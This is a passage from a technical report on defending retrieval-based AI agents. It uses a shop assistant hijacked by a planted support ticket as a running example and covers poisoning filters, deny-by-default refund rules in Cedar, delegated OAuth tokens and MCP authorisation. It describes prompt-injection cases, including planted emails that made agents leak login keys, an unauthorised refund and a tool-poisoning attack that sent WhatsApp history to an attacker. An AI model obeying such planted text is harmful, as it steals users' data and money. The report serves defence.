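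Attackers used to struggle to get planted instructions retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that searches of 11 standard collections never returned planted instructions that nobody had adapted to the search. When they optimised the text for a chosen question, retrieval approached 100%, for as little as $0.21 per question. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, leak secret login keys in over 80% of trials. Newer models would probably obey such instructions less often, but that would not keep the email out of the search results.

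Large collections offer some protection against planted text. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted about 3,450 fluent texts in a collection of five million (0.069%). They reached the top ten results for 79.3% of the target questions, a lower rate than in its other tests.

### Filters for planted text

Most published defences are filters that examine each retrieved text before the model reads it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reduced one attack's success rate against one retriever from 90% to between 0% and 2%. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) used a harder test in which attackers could adapt to its filter, and they succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most.

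*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) gives a reason to distrust many of the best results reported for defences. The published code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. A filter can score well by detecting the repeated question, but an attacker can leave it out. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used texts with the repeated question, and five more used texts that stood out by length or repetition.

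Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original planted texts and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them, and the share missed by their rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, rose from 19% to 76%. TrustRAG, another filter, was affected much less. Its released code removed 99.6% of the planted texts with the question and 98.0% without it, but it also removed about one in eight legitimate texts. In a medical collection, the researchers' own version of TrustRAG's main stage went from missing no planted texts to missing 83% once those texts matched the legitimate ones in length.

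*ShieldRAG* (2026) notes that filters that look for suspicious clusters struggle to remove all the texts planted in a mixed attack, because texts from different attack methods do not resemble one another. A filter can also do harm by changing answers that were correct without it, and a falling attack success rate hides this harm. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) therefore compares matched answers to each question to see what harm a defence introduces as well as what it prevents.

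A team should accept a filter's score only if the planted texts in the test lack such giveaways and the developers report how many genuine texts the filter removes. Even a good filter assesses only the text itself. Kumar and Sahaym exclude fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources from their study, and the supplier's false telephone number in case 7 would be one of these.

### Controls on where text comes from

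Provenance is a record of who supplied a document, when, and who approved which version. The software should attach this record to every chunk, and the search should filter by it, for example by retrieving only pages approved by the shop's staff for questions about refunds. The record can also follow the text into later tool calls, which a later section covers. Showing the model an "untrusted" label is much weaker, for the reasons Ye and colleagues found. Provenance doesn't prove that a text is true. If an attacker takes over a supplier's account, everything they write carries the supplier's genuine label.

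Restricting who can add or change documents blocks the simplest poisoning attacks, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the ability to change the collection as the usual precondition for poisoning an index. It does not stop insiders or people using stolen accounts, and it cannot apply to channels meant to accept text from outsiders. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives support tickets and product reviews as examples of legitimate routes into a knowledge base.

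Reviewing new sources catches obvious fakes, but reviewers overlook plausible errors, and an attacker can hide instructions that are not visible on the page. Reviewers should therefore read the extracted text that the index will store. Research has concentrated on filters, so the case for restricting write access and reviewing sources rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

Permission filtering does not stop a poisoned document that the user may read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about documents with a low security classification, which almost anyone may read and which can still carry planted instructions. EchoLeak also worked this way, since the employee was allowed to read the attacker's email. Checking provenance, meanwhile, does not prevent over-sharing. A salary spreadsheet from the head of personnel has an excellent provenance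 record, but if its folder is open to the whole company by mistake, an assistant will quote it to anyone who asks. Few employees would have come across the file before the assistant existed. A permission filter would not help, because it applies the same mistaken permissions.

The planted ticket from the start of the report is a partial exception. Maria may not read other customers' tickets, so a permission filter would keep the man's paragraph out of her session. The shop would lose the useful advice in old tickets, but staff could rewrite the best of it as approved help pages. The filter would not protect a version of the assistant built for support staff, who may read every ticket. If one of them asked about cracked kettles, the search could return the man's paragraph, and only a check on the refund request would stop the payment.

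## What does deny by default mean for a single tool call?

When the hijacked assistant requests a refund on the man's order, the gateway checks whether this customer may be refunded this amount on this order now. The refund goes through only if a rule allows it, so the shop doesn't need a rule that blocks the man or the way he words his messages.

### Permission instead of exclusion

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for shared computers. One, which they trace to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that this makes designers' mistakes easier to notice, because somebody who cannot work without a missing permission will complain, whereas a missing exclusion may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

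Suppose the shop gives its assistant a `change_address` tool and nobody writes a rule for it. Under deny by default, the gateway refuses the call when the first customer asks for a new delivery address, and the support desk hears about it that day. If the gateway blocked only listed calls, the tool would work for everyone, including an attacker trying to redirect another customer's order.

Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check on every access to every object, even during recovery and maintenance. An overnight script that retries failed refunds by contacting the payment system directly would violate this principle, however good the gateway's rules were. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. The "always allow" option in coding agents reuses an earlier approval, so a developer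 who chooses it for an ordinary pull request also approves a later one that contains private files.

### Having a tool is different from being allowed to make a call

Suppose the man's order is number 5120 and cost £45. The hijacked assistant requests:

`{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "5120", "amount": 45}}`

A team could put three checks in front of this call. The first is whether the assistant has the tool, which it does. The second compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which describes the form each value must take. The call passes because the order number is a string of digits and the amount is a number. A schema for bank transfers would likewise accept any well-formed account number, whoever owned the account. Only the third check, per-call authorisation, tests whether order 5120 belongs to the customer whose ticket is open.

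*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), the June paper on ScopeGate, examined whether widely used software makes this third check. It audited three open-source frameworks for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit names the exact version of each because such code changes often.

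| Software | What limits the agent by default | What happens to the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The list of tools and, in common cases, a check on the form of the input | The tool runs with them. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but it has no guaranteed veto |
| LlamaIndex | The list of tools, each with a schema | The tool runs with them |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of actions and the permissions of the Stripe key | The toolkit forwards them to Stripe, including the amount and the customer |

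All of them limited which tools an agent could use, but none authorised the argument values by default. In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call in place of a hijacked model's output. LangChain's normal code executed the call, which redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account in a simulated payment system.

Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service in the audit, did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks, and does not present the findings as formal vulnerabilities. The gap matters only where a team connects tools with real effects and relies on the values the model supplies. Developers can close it themselves, for example by having a person approve each call.

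Leaving authorisation to developers is reasonable, because a framework cannot determine which orders are Maria's. But a team that sees the tool list and schema working may wrongly assume that authorisation is handled too.

### ScopeGate on two refund calls

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's implementation of the missing check. Security engineers divide this kind of check into a policy decision point, which decides whether an action may go ahead, and a policy enforcement point, which blocks the action or lets it through. In the shop, the gateway would be the enforcement point and would get each decision from ScopeGate, with no language model involved in the check.

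The shop's policy for `issue_refund` might limit refunds to the current customer's orders, cap them at £50 and require an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request. The payment system can then recognise the repeat and pay only once. When Maria's session starts, the shop's software looks up her orders and finds only number 4417.

| Stage | £38 on order 4417 | £45 on order 5120 |
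|---|---|---|
| Scope: the policy lists this tool | Pass | Pass |
| Allowed values: the order is one of Maria's | Pass | Fail |
| Money ceiling: the amount is a finite number from 0 to 50 | Pass | Not reached |
| Idempotency: trusted software has supplied a key | Pass | Not reached |
| Decision | Allow, because every check passed | Deny |

An error at any stage also counts as a refusal. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment system still has to detect repeated calls. The key must come from trusted software, because a hijacked model could generate a new one for every call.

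Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks, including invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names and odd amounts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 made 40 attempts to write an attack and was shown ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. Of these attempts, 29 were unauthorised calls, which ScopeGate refused, nine were malformed, and two were harmless calls, which it allowed. In a simulated payment service, two cheap models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, requested an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

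These results are unsurprising, because clever wording can do little to affect a comparison between an order number and a short list. There is less evidence on wrongful refusals. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a control that wrongly refused one call in four would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time.

The fixed attacks exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype. Computers use a value called NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The prototype refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but NaN is never greater than any number, so it got through. The corrected version allows a payment only if its amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, which excludes NaN. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle because the code now refuses any amount that it doesn't explicitly allow.

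### Why the rules must be out of the model's reach

Planted text can change the order number in the assistant's request from 4417 to 5120, but not the list of Maria's orders, because the shop's software takes that list from its own records, which the model cannot write to. If the assistant supplied the list as an extra argument, the same planted text could also add 5120 to the list.

A rule in the system prompt, the developers' standing instructions to the model, has the same weakness. If the shop wrote there that the assistant must never refund another customer's order, a good model would usually comply. But Microsoft says such prompts, though useful, "aren't enforceable", because the model receives them in the same stream as retrieved text. The gateway's refusal holds even if the model ignores the rule.

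Developers can also put checks in each tool's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says these checks are more robust than prompts but become hard to audit when security logic is spread over many tools and services. For a shop with three tools, this is a minor problem, and an ownership check inside the refund tool would stop the man just as well.

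*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measured how an outside boundary affects agents' failure rates. In 3,621 trials, agents on four models worked with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and requests. Some tasks included an attacker who adapted to the agent's responses. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, prompted agents failed 57.6% of the time without the boundary and 0.2% of the time with it.

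The definition of failure probably explains part of this difference, since a prompt cannot remove a secret field from a record that a tool has already returned. Millstone and colleagues also work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the boundary. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. The boundary did let some information through, as four answers reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the context.

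### The refund rule in Cedar

ScopeGate's ceiling is one number per tool, so it would allow a £50 refund on a £38 kettle. To tie the limit to the price paid, the shop needs a rule that compares two values. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, it could write:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
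  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.pricePaid
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount > 5000 };
```

Amounts are in pence. The principal is the customer, whose identity comes from the logged-in session. The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The gateway looks up the order in the shop's records and passes the order's real owner and price to Cedar.

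AWS's *Policy Overview* explains that Cedar allows a call only when at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. A call that matches no rule is therefore denied. Maria's refund of 3,800 pence matches only the `permit` rule, so it goes ahead. A refund on the man's order matches neither rule, because Maria doesn't own the order, so Cedar denies it. If Maria asked for £200 back on a £200 order of her own, both rules would match and Cedar would deny that too.

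The flaw in ScopeGate's prototype could not arise in this comparison because Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and therefore no NaN. It could still arise in software that prepares the amount for Cedar.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach Cedar rules to the gateway of AgentCore, the platform later involved in the AgentCorruption attack. With rules attached, the gateway blocks every tool call that they do not allow. It also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always refuse. However, the rules cover only calls that pass through the gateway, and the request for credentials in AgentCorruption never left the agent's virtual machine.

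A sensible-looking rule can still leave a gap. One of AWS's examples lets an authorised user issue refunds below $500. The matching tool call also names an order, but the rule does not check who placed it, so the man's £45 refund would pass unless the refund tool made its own check. Another AWS example blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the tool call, which the model writes, so a hijacked model could supply a recent one. The shop should take the owner, price and date from its own records.

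Software can check Cedar rules for some kinds of error before anyone uses them. Cedar has no loops or stored state, so an analyser can turn a set of rules into a mathematical formula and prove things about it. AWS gives the example of a rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, which can never allow anything. In another example, adding a condition to an exception in a discount rule makes the rule allow more, although the change looks stricter. The analyser finds an order that the old rule refused and the new one allows, such as one for 73 limited-edition items. An analyser cannot determine whether the shop meant to write £50 or £500.

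Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, could express the same refund rule, but the policy author has to write the default. Without the line `default allow := false`, a request that matches no rule produces "undefined" instead of a refusal. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) warn in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* that some enforcement points may then let the request through.

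### Two specifications called ACS

Cedar and Rego policies can determine whether a call is allowed, but they don't specify when an agent should request a decision or what information it should send. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* covers both. It is part of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit and remains in public preview. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reported its announcement in early June.

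The specification names eight interception points where the agent's software pauses for a policy decision. The last column gives a possible check for the shop at each point.

| Interception point | When it occurs | Possible check in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Tool descriptions match the approved copies |
| `input` | When a request arrives | The ticket comes from a logged-in customer |
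| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its context | The context contains no other customer's ticket |
| `post_model_call` | Before software acts on the model's response | The response requests no more than one refund |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The refund rule allows the call |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool result returns to the model | The order record contains no card number |
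| `output` | Before the final answer leaves | Links and images use approved addresses only |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | The log contains every refused call |

A check at `output` could have blocked the image address that carried the data out in EchoLeak, but a check at `pre_tool_call` would have had no effect.

At each point, the policy can allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it. A warning records a concern but lets the action proceed, so it does not stop an attack. Escalation sends the action to an approver, which suits refunds above £50 better than the refusal in the Cedar example. The toolkit's current version adds a fifth result, `transform`, which replaces a value, for example by removing private details from an answer.

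The specification also fails closed, which means that a tool call is denied if a policy crashes, if the evidence the policy needs is missing, or if an escalation has no approval system to receive it.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that Microsoft's software is only the decision point. The program that runs the agent is the enforcement point, so it must request a decision at each stage and apply the result. Each request must include a complete description of the situation, because the decision software stores nothing between calls. If a developer forgets to connect `pre_tool_call`, the refund rule never runs, and failing closed does not help.

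OWASP's Agent Control Standard is a separate project with the same initials. It started in May 2026 as an open standard, and its launch announcement listed Zenity as the press contact. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the standard as a donation. *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way for agent platforms to provide hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect and control an agent. The two projects overlap, but a product that supports one does not necessarily support the other, so a buyer who sees "ACS support" on a product page should check which standard the product supports.

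### Who writes the rules, and what do they cost?

Every tool needs a rule written by someone who understands the business. In the shop, the payments team knows what a legitimate refund looks like, while the assistant's developers know which tools it needs. Millstone and colleagues divide authority in the same way, so that the owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and an agent's developers can only narrow it. If the payments team set a limit of £50, the developers could lower it to £20 for a trial but could not raise it to £100.

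Wrong or missing rules stop legitimate work. In Millstone and colleagues' trials, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the boundary in place. Task completion alone is a misleading measure, though, because some of the tasks completed without the boundary had exposed protected data. When the researchers counted only useful work done without such failures, completion rose by 21.8 percentage points with the boundary (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

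A team can find many wrongful refusals before they affect customers. AgentCore has a log-only mode, which records what the rules would have decided without enforcing it. The shop could run new rules this way for a week and look for legitimate refunds they would have blocked. The new rules block nothing during that week, so the trial should come before release or run alongside older rules that the gateway still enforces.

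The team also has to decide what to tell the model about a refusal. If the error message states that order 5120 belongs to someone else, a model that made a mistake can correct it, but an attacker may learn how the rule works. Millstone and colleagues return only a general failure message. ScopeGate's adaptive attacker saw the reasons for its refusals and still got nothing through, so an explanation probably does little harm when the rule is a simple ownership check.

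Delay should be the smallest drawback. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an overview of that project, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate a single rule. Independent measurements are scarce, but even a delay a hundred times longer would be hard to notice in a conversation with a language model. The order lookup will probably take longer than evaluating the rule. Human approval takes longer still, which is a reason to reserve it for a few large refunds.

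### May a model draft the rules?

Mellafe Zuvic's requirements for ScopeGate don't allow any part of a policy to come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the model drafts it before release. This excludes a growing class of products and research systems, including AgentCore, which converts plain English into Cedar policies.

Models often make mistakes when they write access rules from a single prompt. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave a model 372 written access requirements to turn into Rego, and 15.3% of the results were correct with a single prompt. The figure rose to 50.3% when the system first broke each requirement into parts, such as who may do what and under which conditions, and then checked the code automatically. To count as correct, a rule had to compile, pass a style checker and give the right result in two kinds of test, so some of the failures were style problems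 rather than security problems.

When a requirement limited access to a record's owner, the single prompt's output omitted that condition 60% of the time. In the shop, this omission would let any customer get a refund on any order. The structured system's output included the condition every time on this set of requirements.

Cedar produced better results in a different test. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared drafted policies with correct ones in 200 cases. A model working directly produced an equivalent policy in 66.0% of cases, while the AutoCedar system did so in 89.0%. The system splits the requirements into small statements, has a person or another language model approve each one, and proves that the final policy stays within the approved limits.

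Proving that a policy matches its specification does not catch a mistake in the specification. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets "band members" download her new album. A rule that checks only for the role "band member" admits members of every band on the service. If a reviewer approves that reading, every later check will confirm that the policy follows it.

Translating a rule back into plain language and comparing it with the original sentence also catches many errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this method found 26 of 31 errors. In the other five, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. A hurried human reviewer could easily miss these too.

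*Progent* goes further and drafts rules while the agent is working. In this system, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, a model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone. It may propose changes as tool results arrive. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to summarise this week's complaints. The first policy allows only searches. If a planted ticket persuades the drafting model to add `issue_refund`, a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

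A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one refused. The version with refunds fails this test and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mostly with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they approved every widening of the policy automatically to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depended on the drafting model's judgement and strict enforcement of the policies it wrote, not on the solver's guarantee. On AgentDojo, the first policy with no later changes reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were widenings, so that person would have had few to review.

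*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its own limits. The solver protects against this only if someone rejects the bad changes, so an employee who approves them just to get back to work would remove the guarantee.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest, which is a more basic problem for a public assistant because the shop's users are strangers. If the man opened a ticket asking for a refund on Maria's order, a model that drafted the policy from his request might write one that allows the refund. His text would then have influenced both the call and the rule used to check it. Mellafe Zuvic's ban prevents this circularity.

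The ban is harder to justify for rules that a model drafts before release, when no attacker's text is present and people can review and test the result. The error rates above are a reason to distrust an unreviewed draft, but people also forget ownership conditions. Testing the gateway directly with the man's order would expose the omission whether a person or a model wrote the rule. During a session, the model should only be able to narrow what people have approved. Progent supports this through fixed policies that its drafts cannot override. If Maria had three orders, a draft could limit refunds to the one in her ticket. If the draft named the wrong order, Maria would have to wait for her refund, but the man still could not get his.

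## Whose permissions does an agent use, and what does a tool gateway check?

The refund rule compares the owner of an order with the customer whose ticket is open. If the man could make the gateway treat his session as Maria's, the rule would approve the wrong refund. Requests to the order and payment systems behind the gateway also need to identify the person they are for, but in a careless set-up they identify only the assistant.

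### Three ways to give the assistant access

Software gains access to a service by presenting an access token, a string the service can verify. The shop could create one service account for the assistant and use that account's token for every customer. It could let the assistant use Maria's own token, which her browser received when she logged in. Or it could obtain a delegated token, which names Maria as the customer and the assistant as the program acting for her.

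Suppose Maria has since bought a toaster (order 4390) that arrived intact, and that customers can change their delivery address on the shop's website. The table shows how the shop's systems would treat requests from a hijacked assistant in her session if those systems relied only on the token.

| Request | Shared service account | Maria's own token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the cracked kettle (4417) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
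| Refund the man's order (5120) | Wrongly allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Change Maria's delivery address | Refused | Wrongly allowed | Refused |
| Refund the toaster (4390) | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly allowed |

With the service account, the assistant can refund any order because it serves every customer, but it cannot change an address because nobody gave it that permission. With Maria's token, it cannot access other customers' orders, but it can do everything she can do on the website. The delegated token names both Maria and the assistant. If the receiving system checks both names, the assistant can act only on Maria's orders and only in the ways it has been permitted to. A payment system that checks only the customer's name would treat the delegated token as Maria's own.

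The choice also affects what the log records. With a service account, the log shows only that the assistant paid a refund. With Maria's token, it shows that Maria changed her address, although she didn't. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people now commonly let agents use their personal credentials, and warns that this makes it hard to establish who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying that identity to the user or system that operates it.

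Using a user's own token is riskier still in the version of the assistant for support staff, because they are allowed to read every ticket. Millstone and colleagues point out that a person opens one record and decides what to carry elsewhere, whereas an agent can collect every record the credential gives access to.

### Permission as an intersection

None of the three tokens stops the refund on the toaster. Maria owns it and the assistant may issue refunds, but her ticket is about the kettle. The assistant's permission should therefore be

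P(effective) = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task)

where each P is a set of permitted actions and ∩ keeps only the actions found in all three. Maria may get back up to the price of anything she bought. The assistant may refund up to £50 on any order, and the task covers order 4417 only. What remains is a refund of up to £38 on the kettle. Trusted software, not the model, has to define the task, for example by having Maria pick the order from a list when she opens her ticket.

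The rule needs an exception for actions the shop takes on its own behalf. Maria has no right to send email from the shop's address, so a strict intersection would block her confirmation. Hardy's compiler needed a similar exception to record usage statistics. The shop can let the assistant send this email in the shop's name, with the recipient fixed, and keep that permission separate from anything the assistant does for Maria.

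### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting a program use someone's account without their password. An authorisation server, which the shop runs or rents, issues the tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another. Their specification, RFC 8693, dates from 2020 and was not written for language models, but it fits the shop's case:

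1. Maria logs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that names her. The shop's software keeps this token away from the model.
2. The model requests a refund. The gateway sends the authorisation server Maria's token as the `subject_token` (whom the request is for) and the assistant's token as the `actor_token` (who will act). It also states the audience, meaning the service that will receive the new token, and the scope, meaning the kinds of action it should permit.
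3. The gateway proves its own identity. If the server skipped this check, a thief with Maria's token could trade it for others.
4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Maria. Her token can include a `may_act` entry that names a program allowed to do so.
5. The server issues a new token, which the gateway attaches to the refund request.

The new token might contain:

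```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796126460
}
```

Here `sub` is the customer, `act` is the program acting for her, and `aud` is the audience. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds, so the token lasts one minute, as in one of Jones and colleagues' examples. The short lifetime matters because the exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens. If Maria logs out and the server cancels her original token, the new one may keep working until it expires.

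RFC 8693 leaves important choices to whoever runs the authorisation server. The actor token is optional, and without it the server can issue only a token that lets the assistant impersonate Maria. The standard also does not require the new token to permit less than the old one. Even a narrow scope such as `refunds:create` does not limit the refund to order 4417 or to £38. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details, but the payment system has to be able to interpret them. Most teams will still rely on the gateway's refund rule to check the order and the amount.

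### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the assistant passes refunds to a separate refund agent, which also works for the shop's staff and may pay up to £500. The refund agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, whose `act` entry now contains another:

`"act": { "sub": "refund-agent", "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" } }`

The outer name is the current actor and the inner name is the previous one. Jones and colleagues allow the payment system to base its decision only on the token's main entries, including Maria and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. The hijacked assistant can therefore use the refund agent as a confused deputy. If the assistant requests a £200 refund on a £200 order of Maria's, the payment system applies the refund agent's £500 limit and pays, although the assistant's own limit is £50.

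The authorisation server can prevent this by applying the intersection at every exchange, so that each new token permits no more than the one it replaces. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting scope and lifetime but do not require it. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is intended to reduce permissions as they pass along such a chain.

Agents from different companies also need a common format for describing who is acting for whom. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications supply the parts for describing a chain of actors, but no consistent way to do it across different kinds of token. That draft was one person's proposal, and its first version expired on 1 November 2026. For now, companies that connect their agents have to agree on the details themselves.

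### What the current MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorisation optional. Servers that agents reach over the web should follow the document's OAuth rules if they support authorisation, while servers on the user's machine take credentials from that machine's settings.

For those that use the OAuth rules, the two most important requirements here are that a client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must refuse any token meant for another. Suppose an intruder controls the outside company's email server from case 9. Each request from the shop brings a token, which the intruder could present to the order system. The order system would refuse it because the token names the email server as its audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that this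 protection is weaker where the authorisation server cannot bind tokens to an audience.

A server must also not pass a client's token to another service. If the shop's order server forwarded Maria's token to a delivery company, the company would have to accept a token meant for someone else, which the audience check is supposed to prevent. The order server needs a separate token, issued by the delivery company's authorisation server. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), written before the July revision, notes that the protocol forbids forwarding tokens but leaves developers to work out how a server can act for the user when it calls other services. Token exchange is one way to do this.

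The specification also includes a procedure called step-up. When a token lacks permission for a call, the server can reply with the scopes the call needs, and the client should then request a token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. This suits long tasks, but permissions tend to accumulate. A planted ticket that makes an agent attempt a new kind of call could also trigger a request for wider access, which a hurried employee might approve. The shop can prevent this by setting a fixed maximum on the assistant's scopes at the authorisation server.

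### How many public servers comply?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers by searching the internet. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without any login, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The MCP specification allows servers without a login, and most of the open ones sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

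The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common type, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself. Some servers let an attacker register a program with the attacker's own return address. If a victim then approved the login, the server sent the code that gives access to the victim's account to that address. The July revision discourages dynamic registration but keeps it for compatibility.

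These 119 are not a fair sample of the 2,428 OAuth servers, because Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that offered dynamic registration, then dropped those they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. They also did not test whether servers check a token's audience or forward the token. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes the audience check as "still widely omitted", but nobody seems to have published how often servers follow either rule.

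Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found a much lower share of open servers, 7 of 76 (9%). The difference comes largely from one hosting platform, Smithery, which hosted 56 of the 76 servers and puts its own login in front of them. Of the other 20, seven (35%) were open, which is close to the larger survey's result.

### What NIST has published

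NIST describes its AI Agent Standards Initiative as having three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST's most specific work on identity comes from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses.

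This has not yet produced a standard that teams can follow. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the concept paper, a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and still invites comments. The blog post gives the clearest practical advice, arguing that teams can already issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience. It also warns against asking users to approve every request, because people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without reading. Consumer products are harder, since a company may be unable to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

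### What the gateway checks, in order

A gateway puts these identities to use. For the shop, a sensible order is:

| Check | Question | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caller identity | Is this the support assistant, acting for a customer who is logged in? | A call that names someone else's session |
| 2. Registered tool | Has the shop approved this tool on this server? | `change_address`, which nobody registered |
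| 3. Tool description | Does it match the approved copy? | `send_email` with an added sentence |
| 4. Policy | Do the rules allow these argument values? | A refund on the man's order |
| 5. Rate limit | Has the assistant made too many such calls? | An eleventh refund within an hour |
| 6. Audit record | Has the gateway recorded the decision? | Any call while the log is unavailable |

The gateway checks identity first because the policy depends on it. It applies the rate limit after the policy check so that refused calls do not use up the allowance for genuine refunds. This order lets an attacker keep trying refused calls, so the shop also needs an alert for repeated refusals. The audit record should cover refusals as well as approvals, and the gateway should write it before the tool runs.

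Audit records are more useful if an intruder cannot edit them undetected. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. If every record includes the hash of the record before it, an altered refund entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

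### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

The changed description in case 9 is an example of tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions in a tool's description, name or parameter notes. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the tool's description can influence how the agent uses every other tool.

Invariant Labs demonstrated this with WhatsApp in April 2025. A user's agent was connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a second server, controlled by the researchers, that offered a harmless-looking tool. After the user approved the tool, the second server replaced its description with one containing instructions about WhatsApp. The agent followed them and used the trusted server to send the user's message history to the attacker's number.

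Pinning, the comparison with an approved copy described in case 9, can prevent such a switch. The gateway can store a hash instead of the full text, but it must compare descriptions when the agent lists the tools, before the model receives them. Checking only when the agent calls a tool would have missed the WhatsApp attack, because the harmful calls went to a tool whose description had not changed.

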